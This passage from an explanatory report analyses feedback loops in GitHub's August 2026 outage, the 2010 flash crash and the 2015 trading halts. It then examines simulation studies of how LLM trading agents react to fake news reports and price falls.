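An autoscaler that tracks the main service's processor use can remove replicas just when the service needs more of them. Suppose a sidecar allows 100 requests at once and each takes 50 milliseconds, so it can pass 2,000 requests a second. If a slow database stretches each request to 200 milliseconds, the sidecar can pass only 500 a second. The main service then does a quarter of the work, so its processor use might fall from 60% to 15%, and the autoscaler would remove replicas.

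GitHub hasn't said which metric its policy used. Hochstein (2026), in *GitHub, autoscaling, and the component substitution fallacy*, describes the same effect in a 2021 outage at Slack, where threads waited for slow responses while processors were mostly idle. Slack's autoscaler also had a rule that counted busy threads.

At GitHub, requests backed up until four HAProxy load-balancer nodes in the Central US data center reached their network flow limit, roughly the number of connections they could handle. GitHub's gateway sends its identity checks through these nodes, so logins and other authenticated requests failed across many services. The gateway retried the failed checks, which put more load on the internal load balancers.

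Engineers moved some of the traffic to Northern Virginia. They also paused HAProxy on all four saturated nodes at once, which brought "immediate broad recovery", and most services were back by 16:36. GitHub doesn't explain why removing four load-balancer nodes helped. Pausing them probably dropped their stuck connections and sent new requests to nodes with spare capacity, much as restarting AWS's lease manager emptied its queues. Removing load-balancer nodes had caused errors at AWS, but those nodes were healthy.

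The service that issues the tokens programs need to use Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, took until 21:02 to recover. Slow replies from an internal endpoint had triggered a retry bug in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, so that one failed token request could produce many more. Traffic rose from the normal 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. At the peak, the bug caused roughly nine in ten requests.

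Hochstein (2026) quotes much of GitHub's account in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* and points out that the gateway and VS Code retried independently. Hochstein also notes that GitHub couldn't send a corrected VS Code to every user during an outage, so it had to stop the loop on its own servers.

### Blocking traffic and letting it back in

Engineers reduced the gateway's retries and had the load balancers answer token requests with a 403 ("forbidden") error. The requests no longer reached the token service, so its load fell. GitHub's wording suggests that a 403 did not set off the VS Code bug the way a slow or failed reply did. Engineers then readmitted the traffic one site at a time.

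Gradual readmission keeps the load within the token service's capacity, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the service can handle 20,000 requests a second, normal demand is 8,000, and clients without a token send ten times their normal traffic. Readmitting everyone at once brings 80,000 requests a second, and the service fails again. If the clients are split into ten equal groups, readmitting one group brings 8,000. Those clients get their tokens and drop back to 800 requests a second, which leaves room for the next group. The load peaks at 15,200 requests a second, when the last group is readmitted.

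If engineers readmit two groups at a time, the load starts at 16,000 and grows by 1,600 with each step. The fourth step brings it to 20,800, which is over the limit. The late steps are the riskiest because recovered clients already use part of the capacity, so early success is weak evidence that the pace is safe.

GitHub got one of these settings wrong nine days later, on 26 August, when a burst of events overloaded a database that Actions, its service for running automated jobs, depends on. GitHub reports that its engineers first set the limits on incoming work slightly too high to protect the database, then had to raise traffic slowly by hand. There was no circuit breaker to reduce the load automatically when the database came under stress, but GitHub plans to add one.

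### The part that agents played

Agents probably helped push GitHub close to its limits. Its growth, which GitHub attributes mainly to agents, had accelerated since December 2025. In April 2026, GitHub explained that this growth was hard to absorb because one pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) can involve a dozen systems, from file storage to search and notifications. Monthly commits (saved changes to code) rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion by August, according to GitHub's chief technology officer in *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (Fedorov, 2026).

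That is growth of about 20% a month, but commits are a rough measure of load. In August GitHub moved a third of its Actions jobs to spare machines, which cut peak processor use on an overloaded cache from 98% to 80%. GitHub estimated that this gave it three months of headroom. If processor use rises in proportion to load, that estimate implies growth of only 7% a month. Neither figure separates out the agents' share, and GitHub hasn't published that share for the peak on 17 August. Scraping attacks on its download service also slowed the recovery that day.

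The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* asks in its subtitle why AI load broke GitHub and not other vendors. GitHub may have received more of the agent traffic, or its systems may have been more fragile. If its systems were more fragile, agents explain the timing of the outages better than their severity.

The retry bug was in ordinary client code. An agent inside VS Code may have been waiting for a token, but a model that needs a Copilot token to run can't trigger retries without one. Copilot also kept working in GitHub's command-line tool and app while failures continued elsewhere, which would be odd if language models' decisions had driven the retry storm.

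Agents that ran on other companies' models could still have repeated failed calls to GitHub's API. To show that they did, GitHub would need to separate agents' requests from other traffic and show that each agent task sent more requests after errors began than before. Logs would also have to show a model turn between one attempt and the next, since otherwise the extra calls could come from a library. Even then, the effect might be too small to matter. If agents normally send a share $s$ of all requests and multiply their own traffic by $m$ during an outage, total load is multiplied by

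$$1 + s(m-1)$$

If agents normally send 30% of the traffic and their traffic quadruples, total load rises to 1.9 times normal. If they normally send 5%, it rises by only 15%. The most convincing evidence would be a test in which GitHub blocked repeated calls from a random half of agents and compared the traffic from each half.

The effect could also be the opposite. An agent that can't download a project may stop and report the problem, and then send less traffic than usual.

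Later incidents haven't settled this. GitHub's reports for 2026 mention several surges of retries:

| Date | What retried | What suffered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19–20 March | Not stated | The service that starts Copilot agent sessions |
| 6 August | Job runners holding jobs that were no longer valid | Assignment of new jobs |
| 17 August | GitHub's gateway and VS Code | Load balancers and the token service |
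| 1 October | A cloud provider's inventory service | The provider's interface for starting runners |
| 19 October | An Actions service reconnecting to its caches | A network link shared with other services |

The March incidents come closest to involving agents. A copy of GitHub's report, posted on enggist, mentions "significant retry amplification" on the second day, when about 99% of requests to the service failed. But users couldn't start new agent sessions at the time, so ordinary programs probably did most of the retrying.

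The programs that retried in the October cases were conventional. On 19 October, an Actions service lost its connections to some caches and immediately tried to reconnect from every server at once. GitHub had already written a limit on new connections, but it only logged violations and did not yet block them.

Accounts of failures at AI providers are no more informative. In August, more than half of Copilot's requests to the model Kimi K3 failed at the peak, and in October several GPT and Grok models became less available. GitHub doesn't mention retries by agents in its accounts of these failures, and no AI provider seems to have published an incident report that attributes a failure to such retries. GitHub was still investigating several late-October outages when it closed the incidents, so it could still find that retries contributed to one of them.

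### Capacity, corrected policies or load shedding

GitHub's management and its critics disagree about what would have prevented the August outage. Fedorov calls it a capacity failure and reports that GitHub has added more than 3 million processor cores. He also writes that no code or configuration change caused the outage. This is consistent with GitHub's finding of a misconfigured autoscaler, since the misconfiguration may have been in place long before traffic exposed it.

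Alejandro Forero Cuervo, who has written about how Google protects its services from overload, called this view "the wrong way to think about this" in a comment quoted in Tsai's *GitHub Outage* (2026). Forero Cuervo argues that some part of a large system will always be full, and that the real fault is that GitHub collapsed when demand exceeded capacity. A full system should instead reject the least important requests and serve the rest, which is called load shedding. Forero Cuervo also argues that clients should slow down after a rejection instead of trying again, and that one customer's overload should never affect another's service.

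The token service example supports Forero Cuervo's argument. GitHub would have needed about ten times the service's normal capacity to absorb the retry storm with capacity alone, and nearly all of it would have been idle on any other day. However, more capacity in the load balancers might well have prevented the original failure, and load shedding doesn't increase the amount of work a service's machines can complete.

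Spare capacity in another location can fail too. On 5 October 2026, calls to databases in a disconnected region waited for their timeouts and piled up until GitHub's job-assignment service ran out of memory. GitHub's jobs then shifted to a healthy region, which also failed (Network Incidents, *GitHub outage, 5 Oct 2026, explained*, 2026). Rejecting the calls quickly would have used much less memory than letting them wait.

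Load shedding works only if rejecting a request uses few resources. Suppose a service can complete 1,000 requests a second, and a rejection uses a tenth of the resources of a completed request. At 1,500 requests a second, the service can complete 944 and reject the rest. At 8,000, rejections use most of its capacity and it completes only 222. At 10,000, it completes none. This is a good reason to reject requests at the load balancer, as GitHub did, before they reach the overloaded service.

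A service also has to choose what to reject. During its outage, AWS limited background work in Lambda so that programs with someone waiting for an answer could run. With overload protection for Git, the system that stores code, GitHub served 6.4% more traffic in August and cut the longest delays by 78%. Relaxing a limit can cause trouble, however. In November 2025, engineers raised a rate limit for one customer in GitHub's European service, and the extra traffic exhausted an internal load balancer, according to GitHub's incident report (2025). About 10% of requests failed across the affected service.

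Most of the repairs GitHub listed for the August outage correct policies. They include autoscaling rules that cover sidecars, a fix for VS Code, and a review of retry limits in gateways and clients. Hochstein agrees that GitHub should fix these defects but warns against what the researcher David Woods calls the component substitution fallacy, the belief that a system becomes reliable once engineers have found and replaced its faulty parts. Hochstein argues that every large system is full of undiscovered defects yet runs most of the time, so a single defect is rarely enough to bring it down, and engineers should study how the parts interact.

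The AWS outage fits this argument well. The race between the Enactors required an unusual delay and a badly timed clean-up, and the lease manager failed later for a different reason. But the argument can be overstated, because fixing the race would have prevented everything that followed that night, and some of GitHub's repairs, such as the retry limits, already deal with interactions between programs.

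Hochstein observes that every service behaves differently under load, so each one needs its own autoscaling policy, and the team that writes it usually has no special training in control. Only a load test can show whether the policy works. For a case like GitHub's, the test would have to slow down the services behind the one being scaled as well as add traffic, or the sidecar might never reach its limit.

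Load tests should also include LLM agents, because they may not respond to rejections the way older clients do. GitHub's 403 errors helped with VS Code, but an agent could take "forbidden" to mean that its credentials are wrong and start requesting new ones, which would add load to the authentication system. A 503 error ("service unavailable") would be less ambiguous, particularly if it included a waiting time. VS Code might have kept retrying after a 503, so a service with both kinds of client may need to send them different errors.

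## Execution algorithms and trading halts in flash crashes

Financial markets have feedback loops like those in computing, but they run through prices and trading volume instead of server load. The best-documented case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. An automated program was setting its selling pace based on trading volume, which its own sales may have increased. LLM agents did not exist yet, so the crash is evidence only about conventional algorithms.

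### Order books and market makers

For each asset, an exchange keeps an order book, which lists the waiting offers to buy and sell with their prices and quantities. A large sale uses up the highest buy offers first and then has to accept lower ones, so the price falls until new buyers arrive.

A market maker offers to buy and to sell at the same time and earns the small gap between the two prices. High-frequency traders often do the same with programs that react within milliseconds. Both try to hold very little of the asset at any moment. An execution algorithm splits an investor's large trade into small orders, and each order needs someone to take the other side.

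### The sale on 6 May 2010

The standard account is a joint report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*. The report centers on the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that day.

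The fund company Waddell & Reed wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge against a fall in shares it owned. Its execution algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

| Eastern time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2:32 p.m. | The algorithm starts selling |
| About 2:42 | The steepest part of the fall begins |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange halts E-mini trading for five seconds |
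| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices soon start to rise |
| About 2:52 | The algorithm finishes |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is close to its earlier price |

High-frequency traders and others bought the first contracts, but the high-frequency traders soon resold them, often to one another. According to the staff report, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before the halt, while their combined holdings rose by only about 200. By 2:45:28 the order book had buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning.

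The worst disruption in individual stocks came after the E-mini had begun to recover. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, report that the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Such extreme prices came from placeholder quotes that nobody expected to trade on. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from the security's 2:40 price.

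### Selling by volume

Suppose each contract the algorithm sells causes $h$ further contracts to change hands within the same minute, as high-frequency traders pass it along. Another $B$ contracts a minute would have traded anyway. If the algorithm sells $S_k$ contracts in minute $k$, then in the next minute it sells

$$S_{k+1} = 0.09\,(B + h\,S_k)$$

The loop gain is $0.09h$. When $h$ is above about 11, the gain exceeds 1 and the selling accelerates until the order is finished. If the algorithm counts its own sales as volume, the gain is $0.09(1+h)$ and the threshold for $h$ is about 10.

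On the three days before the crash, about 6,000 E-mini contracts traded per minute on average. With $B = 6{,}000$, the algorithm sells 540 contracts in its first minute, and the rest depends on $h$:

| Further trades per contract sold ($h$) | Loop gain | Contracts sold per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | Stays at 540 | 139 min |
| 5 | 0.45 | Levels off near 980 | 77 min |
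| 10 | 0.90 | Rises toward 5,400 | 22 min |
| 15 | 1.35 | 540, 1,270, 2,250, 3,580, 5,380 and rising | 9 min |

The sale can speed up a great deal without running away. At $h = 10$ it takes 22 minutes, close to the real sale's 20 or so. Kyle notes in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the real sale was fast compared with others of similar size. But its speed doesn't prove that the gain was above 1, especially since E-mini volume on 6 May was more than double its recent average, partly because of bad economic and political news from Europe.

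The calculation is an illustration. It treats $h$ as constant, although traders may pass contracts on faster when they are nervous. Trading records don't give $h$ directly because they don't show which trade caused which. The calculation also leaves out price, which matters because fast selling in the real sale didn't push the price down when there were enough buyers. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 and a half minutes before the halt, or 2,600 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly six and a half minutes afterward, or about 6,000 a minute, while the price was rising.

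A limit on contracts per minute would have kept the sale from accelerating. At 1,000 contracts a minute, the sale would have taken at least 75 minutes, a long time for an investor worried about a falling market. A minimum price would have stopped the algorithm during the crash, but it might have left most of the position unsold.

### Competing explanations

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected as soon as the staff report came out. It called the sale a legitimate hedge by an investor with a $75 billion portfolio and pointed out that the sale made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. In the three and a half minutes before the low, the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales.

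A delay can explain why that last figure is below the 9% target. The algorithm used the previous minute's volume, so if volume grew by 80% from one minute to the next, its share would drop to 5%. Some of its orders may also have gone unfilled. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the seller's trading data, found that half of the seller's orders were limit orders, which trade only at a set price or better. In a falling market, buyers can lower their bids before such an order trades.

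CME Group's figures show that others did most of the selling during the worst minutes, but they don't rule out the algorithm as a cause. The combined holdings of the market makers and high-frequency traders never exceeded 6,000 contracts, and the algorithm sold almost six times that many before the low. These traders could resell its contracts, but they couldn't hold them until the market calmed down.

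Kirilenko and colleagues studied account-level records from the 2010 flash crash. Of more than 15,000 accounts, they classified 16 as high-frequency traders, which made up about 34% of trading volume on the days before the crash and 29% on the day. The relationship between these traders' holdings and prices hardly changed while prices fell, but it did change for slower market makers. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not change their behavior during the crash.

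Shortly before the halt, high-frequency traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts as prices fell further. On normal days, too, they made 55% of the aggressive sales immediately before the best buying price dropped, compared with 34% of aggressive sales overall. Each of their programs keeps its inventory close to a setpoint of zero. That works well when buyers and sellers arrive a few seconds apart, but in a long one-sided sale all the programs try to get rid of the same contracts.

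Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, put more emphasis on the loss of arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY, a fund that holds the S&P 500 shares. The two should have almost the same price, so if the E-mini gets cheaper, arbitrageurs buy it and sell SPY, which spreads the selling across both markets. This trading broke down just before the crash, so the seller had to rely on buyers in the E-mini market alone.

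The gap between the two prices grew to over 1%. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen describes the seller as a victim and estimates the cost to it at $98.6 million to $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the whole order. Menkveld and Yueshen's evidence, which they call suggestive, fits the account data reasonably well. Long-term sellers sold roughly 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, and traders who were probably arbitrageurs bought most of the difference. If those traders stopped buying, the E-mini lost its most important buyers.

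In 2015 US authorities brought a manipulation case against Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London. Sarao ran a program that placed four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the market and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they would hardly ever trade. The program was also a controller, with the orders' distance from the market as its setpoint. This practice, called spoofing, makes supply look larger than it is. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program changed its orders over 81,000 times on 6 May 2010, and they made up 20–29% of the sell side of the order book. Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and admitted contributing to the imbalance between sell and buy orders.

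Aldrich and colleagues consider it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's spoofing caused the crash, even if it contributed to an imbalance. Sarao cancelled the orders at 2:40, about two minutes before the steepest fall. Aldrich and colleagues also found that sell orders so far from the current price had almost no relationship with later price changes. They can't rule out that another algorithm was monitoring those orders and reacted to them.

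CME Group (2015) responded to the charges by repeating its view that the futures market did not cause the crash, and added that regulators had agreed. This is hard to reconcile with the staff report, which places the triggering sale in the E-mini. Aldrich and colleagues agree with the staff report, and in their simulation a large sale in an unsettled market was enough to produce a crash. This result makes the staff report's account plausible, but a simulation can't show how much each cause contributed on the day. The timing makes manipulation the weakest of these explanations. The other three are compatible, since a fast seller, traders with little capacity to hold contracts and a broken link to the stock market would each make the other two more harmful.

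### How a trading halt works

A trading halt is a simple controller. It measures how far a price has moved and, if the move reaches a limit, stops trading for a set time, during which no sale can trigger another.

The E-mini's trading halt is designed for stop orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level. These orders can create positive feedback, because each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. The exchange halts trading if executing such orders would move the price by more than 6 index points. Duffy (2010), CME Group's chairman, testified to the US Senate that the price had fallen 12.75 points in about half a second just before the halt. During the five-second halt, traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, and an auction then set the price at which trading resumed.

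The five-second halt can't have slowed the selling algorithm much. The algorithm based its sales on the previous minute's trading volume, so five seconds without trading lowered that volume by about 8% at most. The algorithm sold faster after the halt than before it. If the halt helped, it did so by giving buyers time to return.

CME Group credits the five-second halt with stopping the crash, and prices began to recover almost immediately after it. But Aldrich and colleagues found another possible cause of the recovery at nearly the same moment. Reports of some SPY trades were arriving later and later, so traders were seeing old prices mixed with new ones. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system started labeling these trades as late, and prices recovered right after that. Traders may have withdrawn because they didn't trust the data and returned once they could tell which prices were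 old. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary, but it would still be unwise to conclude from this one event that a five-second halt is enough to stop a crash.

The E-mini halt also did not stop Accenture's shares from falling. More than three minutes later, they reached one cent. US regulators then introduced halts for individual securities, known as "limit up-limit down", which were severely tested five years after the crash.

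### The halts of 24 August 2015

US markets opened sharply lower on 24 August 2015, with SPY down 5.2% at 9:30 and 7.8% by 9:35. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* cites SEC figures of 1,278 trading halts that day. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, or about three each. Exchange-traded products are mostly exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of assets but trade like a single share. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

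Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, explain how trading halts worked at the time. The system set a price band around a reference price, usually the opening price at first and then an average of recent trades. For larger funds and shares, the band was 10% either way in the first 15 minutes and 5% for most of the rest of the day. If the best bid or offer for a fund or share stayed at the edge of its band for more than 15 seconds, trading in it stopped on all venues for at least five minutes.

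An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because market makers trade one against the other. Suppose a fund holds two shares worth $50 each and its own price drops to $90. A market maker can buy the fund and sell the two shares for $100. Now suppose one of the shares isn't trading and may have lost 30% of its value. The fund could be worth only $85, so buying it at $90 may lose money, and the market maker can't sell the halted share until it trades again. A sensible program stops buying. The fund's price then falls further and may reach the limit that halts trading in the fund as well.

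Many shares were hard to price that morning. According to the SEC summary in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35, although their shares were trading elsewhere. The number of waiting offers for exchange-traded products had fallen by more than 90%.

Late openings can't fully explain why funds traded below the value of their holdings. *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) gives the counterexample of QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 and holds no NYSE shares. All its holdings opened on time, but it still traded about as far below their value as a comparable S&P 500 fund did.

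The halts also delayed the recovery. Nadig points out that about 60% of them came while prices were rising from their lows. Suppose a fund opens at $80 in the panic although its holdings are worth $95. With a 10% band, its price can't go above $88, so buyers who try to correct the error trigger a halt of at least five minutes. If trading then resumes at $88 with a new band, the price can reach $95. Without a band, it might have got there in seconds. But the same band would also have stopped a mistaken jump to $120, because it limits large moves whether or not they correct an error.

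Gerig and Murphy found that ETFs whose prices most closely followed the S&P 500 were 21 times more likely to halt than those that followed it least. This is probably because selling them is the quickest way to sell the whole US market. Funds with the largest jumps in volume were 7 times more likely to halt than those with the smallest, and funds with the largest drops in waiting orders were 5 times more likely. Gerig and Murphy treat the changes in volume and waiting orders as causes of the price swings. This is less certain for volume, because they measured it over the first hour. Most of the first halts had happened by the end of that hour, and they may have changed how much people traded.

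A 7% fall in the S&P 500 would have halted the whole US stock market for 15 minutes, but the official index fell only 5.2%. At real-time prices, the shares held by SPY were down 8%. The index probably fell less because it generally took each share's price from the exchange that listed it. Until an NYSE-listed share opened on the NYSE, the index used its closing price from the previous Friday. The controller for the whole market was therefore using stale data, much like the delayed program in the AWS outage. It's unclear whether a halt would have helped, since SPY was back above its opening price by 9:40.

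### The magnet effect

The prospect of a halt can also speed up selling. People who plan to sell later in the day may sell at once if they fear being locked in, and their sales bring the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam published a theoretical model of it in 1994.

Suppose trading halts when a market is down 5%, the market is already down 4%, and every 1,000 shares sold lower the price by 0.2%. If holders sell 5,000 shares early to avoid being caught by the halt, they trigger it, although nobody has learned anything new. Without the halt rule, they might have sold the same shares over several hours.

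Evidence is mixed on whether prices accelerate toward a trading limit as they near it, which is known as the magnet effect. In *The magnet effect of price limits* (2003), Cho, Russell and colleagues studied five-minute price data from Taiwan, where shares could move only a fixed percentage per day. They found that prices accelerated toward the upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak. One would expect the opposite if panic selling were the main cause. In a 2007 paper, Abad and Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that hit its limit went into an auction of about five minutes, so traders had much less reason to fear being locked in.

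Supporters of the magnet effect theory usually cite China's experience in January 2016. A new rule there stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the main share index and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the rule's first day and again three days later, each time falling from the first to the second within minutes of reopening. The regulator withdrew the rule after four trading days, citing a magnet effect. The two limits were very close together, and traders who missed the short window between them had to wait until the next day. But bad economic news also came out that week, and prices might have fallen 7% anyway.

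All such studies have to separate the pull of the limit from ordinary momentum, because a price approaching a limit is usually already moving fast. A fair test compares similar price moves with and without a nearby limit. The figures from 24 August 2015 don't provide that comparison, although selling in fear of a halt can't explain the 60% of halts that occurred as prices rose.

The theory suggests that short halts are safer than long ones, because hardly anyone would sell in a panic to avoid a five-second wait. But a longer halt gives people more time to check prices and find money to buy with, so a regulator has to weigh that benefit against the incentive to sell early.

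### Which features apply to LLM agents

An LLM agent could easily repeat the mistake in the 2010 sale. An agent told to sell a position at a fixed share of trading volume, with no mention of price, would follow the same rule as Waddell & Reed's algorithm. It could also choose the 9% setting once and leave the trading to a conventional algorithm, which would react much faster than the agent could correct it. A cap on the number of contracts sold per minute would limit the selling in either case.

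In 2010 and 2015, many trading programs reacted to the same few index products. Many LLM agents that read the same prices could also react alike, particularly if they run on the same model. Both kinds of system are also vulnerable to stale data. An LLM agent could mistake the last price of a halted fund for a current one unless its tools also report the halt.

LLM agents probably can't react within milliseconds. The last 12.75-point drop took about half a second, while a single call to even a small model typically took over four seconds in the earlier measurements. An agent at that speed couldn't pass contracts around as high-frequency traders did, so it would add little to $h$ directly. It would also have time for only one model call during a five-second halt, which isn't enough to check the news and reconsider an order.

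LLM agents are too slow for the fastest part of a flash crash, but they could contribute to a magnet effect in slower events. The disruption on 24 August lasted many minutes, and each halt lasted at least five. That is enough time for an agent to read about a halt, decide that a limit is near and sell early.

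## LLM traders in simulated and real markets

Researchers often test a trading agent with a back-test, which replays recorded prices and calculates what the agent would have earned. A back-test can't show feedback because the agent's orders don't change the recorded prices, so even selling a million shares at 10:00 would leave the 10:01 price the same.

In a simulated market with an order book, a sale uses up waiting buy orders, so the next trader sees a different price. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) gives an example with buy orders for 1,900 shares at $28, 1,500 at $27.50 and 2,500 at $27. An agent that sells 4,000 shares gets $27.66 on average, and the best remaining buy order is at $27. If other agents sell because the price fell, it falls further.

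Some simulations replace the order book with a price-impact rule, a formula that lowers the price by a certain amount for each share of net selling. These simulations can also produce feedback, but the researchers choose how strong it is.

### Markets made up of LLM traders

Lopez-Lira's market has eight agents, all running GPT-4o. A share pays an expected dividend of $1.40 per round and cash earns 5%, so a share is worth 1.40/0.05 = $28. In one pair of tests, two agents had no particular strategy, two believed that prices should be higher, two were market makers and two were speculators.

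The price rose toward its fundamental value of $28 when it started at $14, but was still far above $28 after 15 rounds when it started at $56. Lopez-Lira concludes that under these conditions the agents corrected undervaluation better than overvaluation. But the group had two optimists and no pessimists, which would push the price up from either starting point. The sample prompt for market makers also includes an instruction to place orders just above and below the current price, which would help keep a wrong price in place. In another example in the paper, a market opened at $56 and traded at $28 one round later, so the result may depend on the mix of agents or on chance.

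The agents followed their instructions even when doing so lost them money. An agent instructed to follow trends might therefore keep selling during a crash.

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a laboratory market known for producing bubbles when people trade in it. In the single-model version, 20 identical copies of a model traded with one another, according to the survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025). Large bubbles did not reliably appear, and the models' strategies varied less than people's. However, the asset had a known value, unlike real shares.

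Bubbles did appear in TwinMarket, a simulation in which up to 1,000 LLM agents also exchanged opinions on a social network. Another survey, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), describes how optimism spread among the agents and became self-fulfilling. The social network may explain the difference, but the two markets also differed in other ways.

### Agents that sell on the same news

Many researchers fear a crash that would start with bad news. Many agents running on the same few models would read it the same way and sell at the same time. The falling price would trigger stop-loss orders, and the extra trading would speed up execution algorithms that sell a fixed share of volume. Their sales would lower the price again, giving the agents another reason to sell.

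*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tests much of this chain with a price-impact rule. Three models, gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash, were each shown 108 market snapshots three times. Each model held 300 shares and chose to buy, sell or hold. Half of the snapshots included an unsourced report that US regulators were investigating the company. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time the report appeared and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position. Without the report, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if its position had already lost money.

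Simulated agents then traded according to these measured probabilities for an hour, each deciding once every four minutes. Conventional value traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below the asset's value of $100. The researchers tried three shocks: the fake report, a program selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, and a larger program that caused a crash the size of the one in 2010.

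| Agents | Average deepest fall, fake report | Sell program | 2010-sized crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Luna | 9.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 Gemini | 9.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% |

The fake report caused a large price fall with all three models, but this involved little feedback, because the agents sold in response to the report and would have done so at a steady price. The other two columns do show feedback, since DeepSeek and Gemini agents sold because the price had fallen. Luna agents ignored price changes, so their loop gain was zero.

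A simple calculation reproduces some of these figures. The sell program sells 200 shares a second, and the value traders buy that many when the price is $2.50 too low, which is close to the 2.6% in the table. After the fake report, about 373 of the 400 DeepSeek agents see it and sell 112,000 shares over four minutes, or 467 a second. Selling steadily at that rate would lower the price by about 5.8%. The simulated fall was larger, probably because each agent sold its 300 shares in a single order and the rule made orders move the price more as volatility rose.

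Splitting each sale into four cut the share of runs with a crash (a price fall of at least 5%) from around 90% to zero with 200 agents, but every run still crashed with 400. This may be because steady selling alone would lower the price by about 2.9% with 200 agents but by more than 5% with 400.

DeepSeek agents that decided every minute instead of every four deepened the 2010-sized crash to 35.9%, because they sold more before it ended. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, the fake report caused a crash in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% of runs with 600.

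Luna also made live decisions during the ten minutes after the report, using prices that the agents' own sales had moved. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400, so the result doesn't depend on the table of probabilities.

The agents could not look anything up, which probably made them easier to fool. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 tests that used two real hoaxes, a 2013 tweet from the hacked Associated Press account and a fake 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Nearly all of these replies included a caveat that the news needed confirmation, which an agent with a search tool could have looked for. But all three models sold everything in response to a fake press release that cost Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 2000.

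Testing a model on a famous hoax can make it look more careful than it is. Gemini often recognized the 2013 hoax tweet, which mentioned Barack Obama by name, and sold on it in 28% of tests. When the researchers replaced his name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96%.

The size of the simulated market also matters. Each agent held about $30,000 of the same thinly traded stock, which is probably more than most small investors would hold. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 such agents crashed the price in every run.

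### Stop-losses, forced selling and halts

In the same simulation, a rule that sold an agent's shares after a 3% loss caused the price to fall by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, as one wave of forced sales triggered the next. A rule that stopped the agent from trading after the same loss did not start this cascade.

The US limit up-limit down pause never started in 300 runs with the fake report and 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the price fell slowly enough for the five-minute average that sets the price band to fall with it. In the more sudden 2010-sized crash, trading paused about twice per run, which reduced the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3% to 12.9%.

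The sell programs ran on a fixed schedule, so these tests don't show whether agents would speed up an algorithm that follows volume, like the one in 2010.

*CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates more of the conventional traders, this time with an order book. A rule-based market maker cuts its orders by up to three quarters as the price falls, and a trend follower sells after declines. A trader with borrowed money must sell part of its holding whenever its equity falls below a minimum. That sale lowers the price and can trigger another forced sale.

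The language model in CrashGym chooses, before the crash, whether to make the borrower sell early or to place a large standing buy order, but it doesn't act as a trader. In 24 simulated markets, the choices of a model called Luna were worse than the best choice by an average of 8.9 units, or 3.8 units when it could first experiment on a copy of the market. The improvement of 5.1 units is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 9.5. Officials in a real crash would have more than two options and no accurate copy of the market to try them on. Adding LLM traders to a market like this one would test the feared chain of events more directly, because the market maker could withdraw in response to their selling.

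### Correlation between models

Using several models would spread the risk if they made different mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* tested this with seven models in 64 market scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and value explained, then measured how strongly the rest was correlated. If each remainder has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation is $\rho$, the average of $N$ traders has variance

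$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

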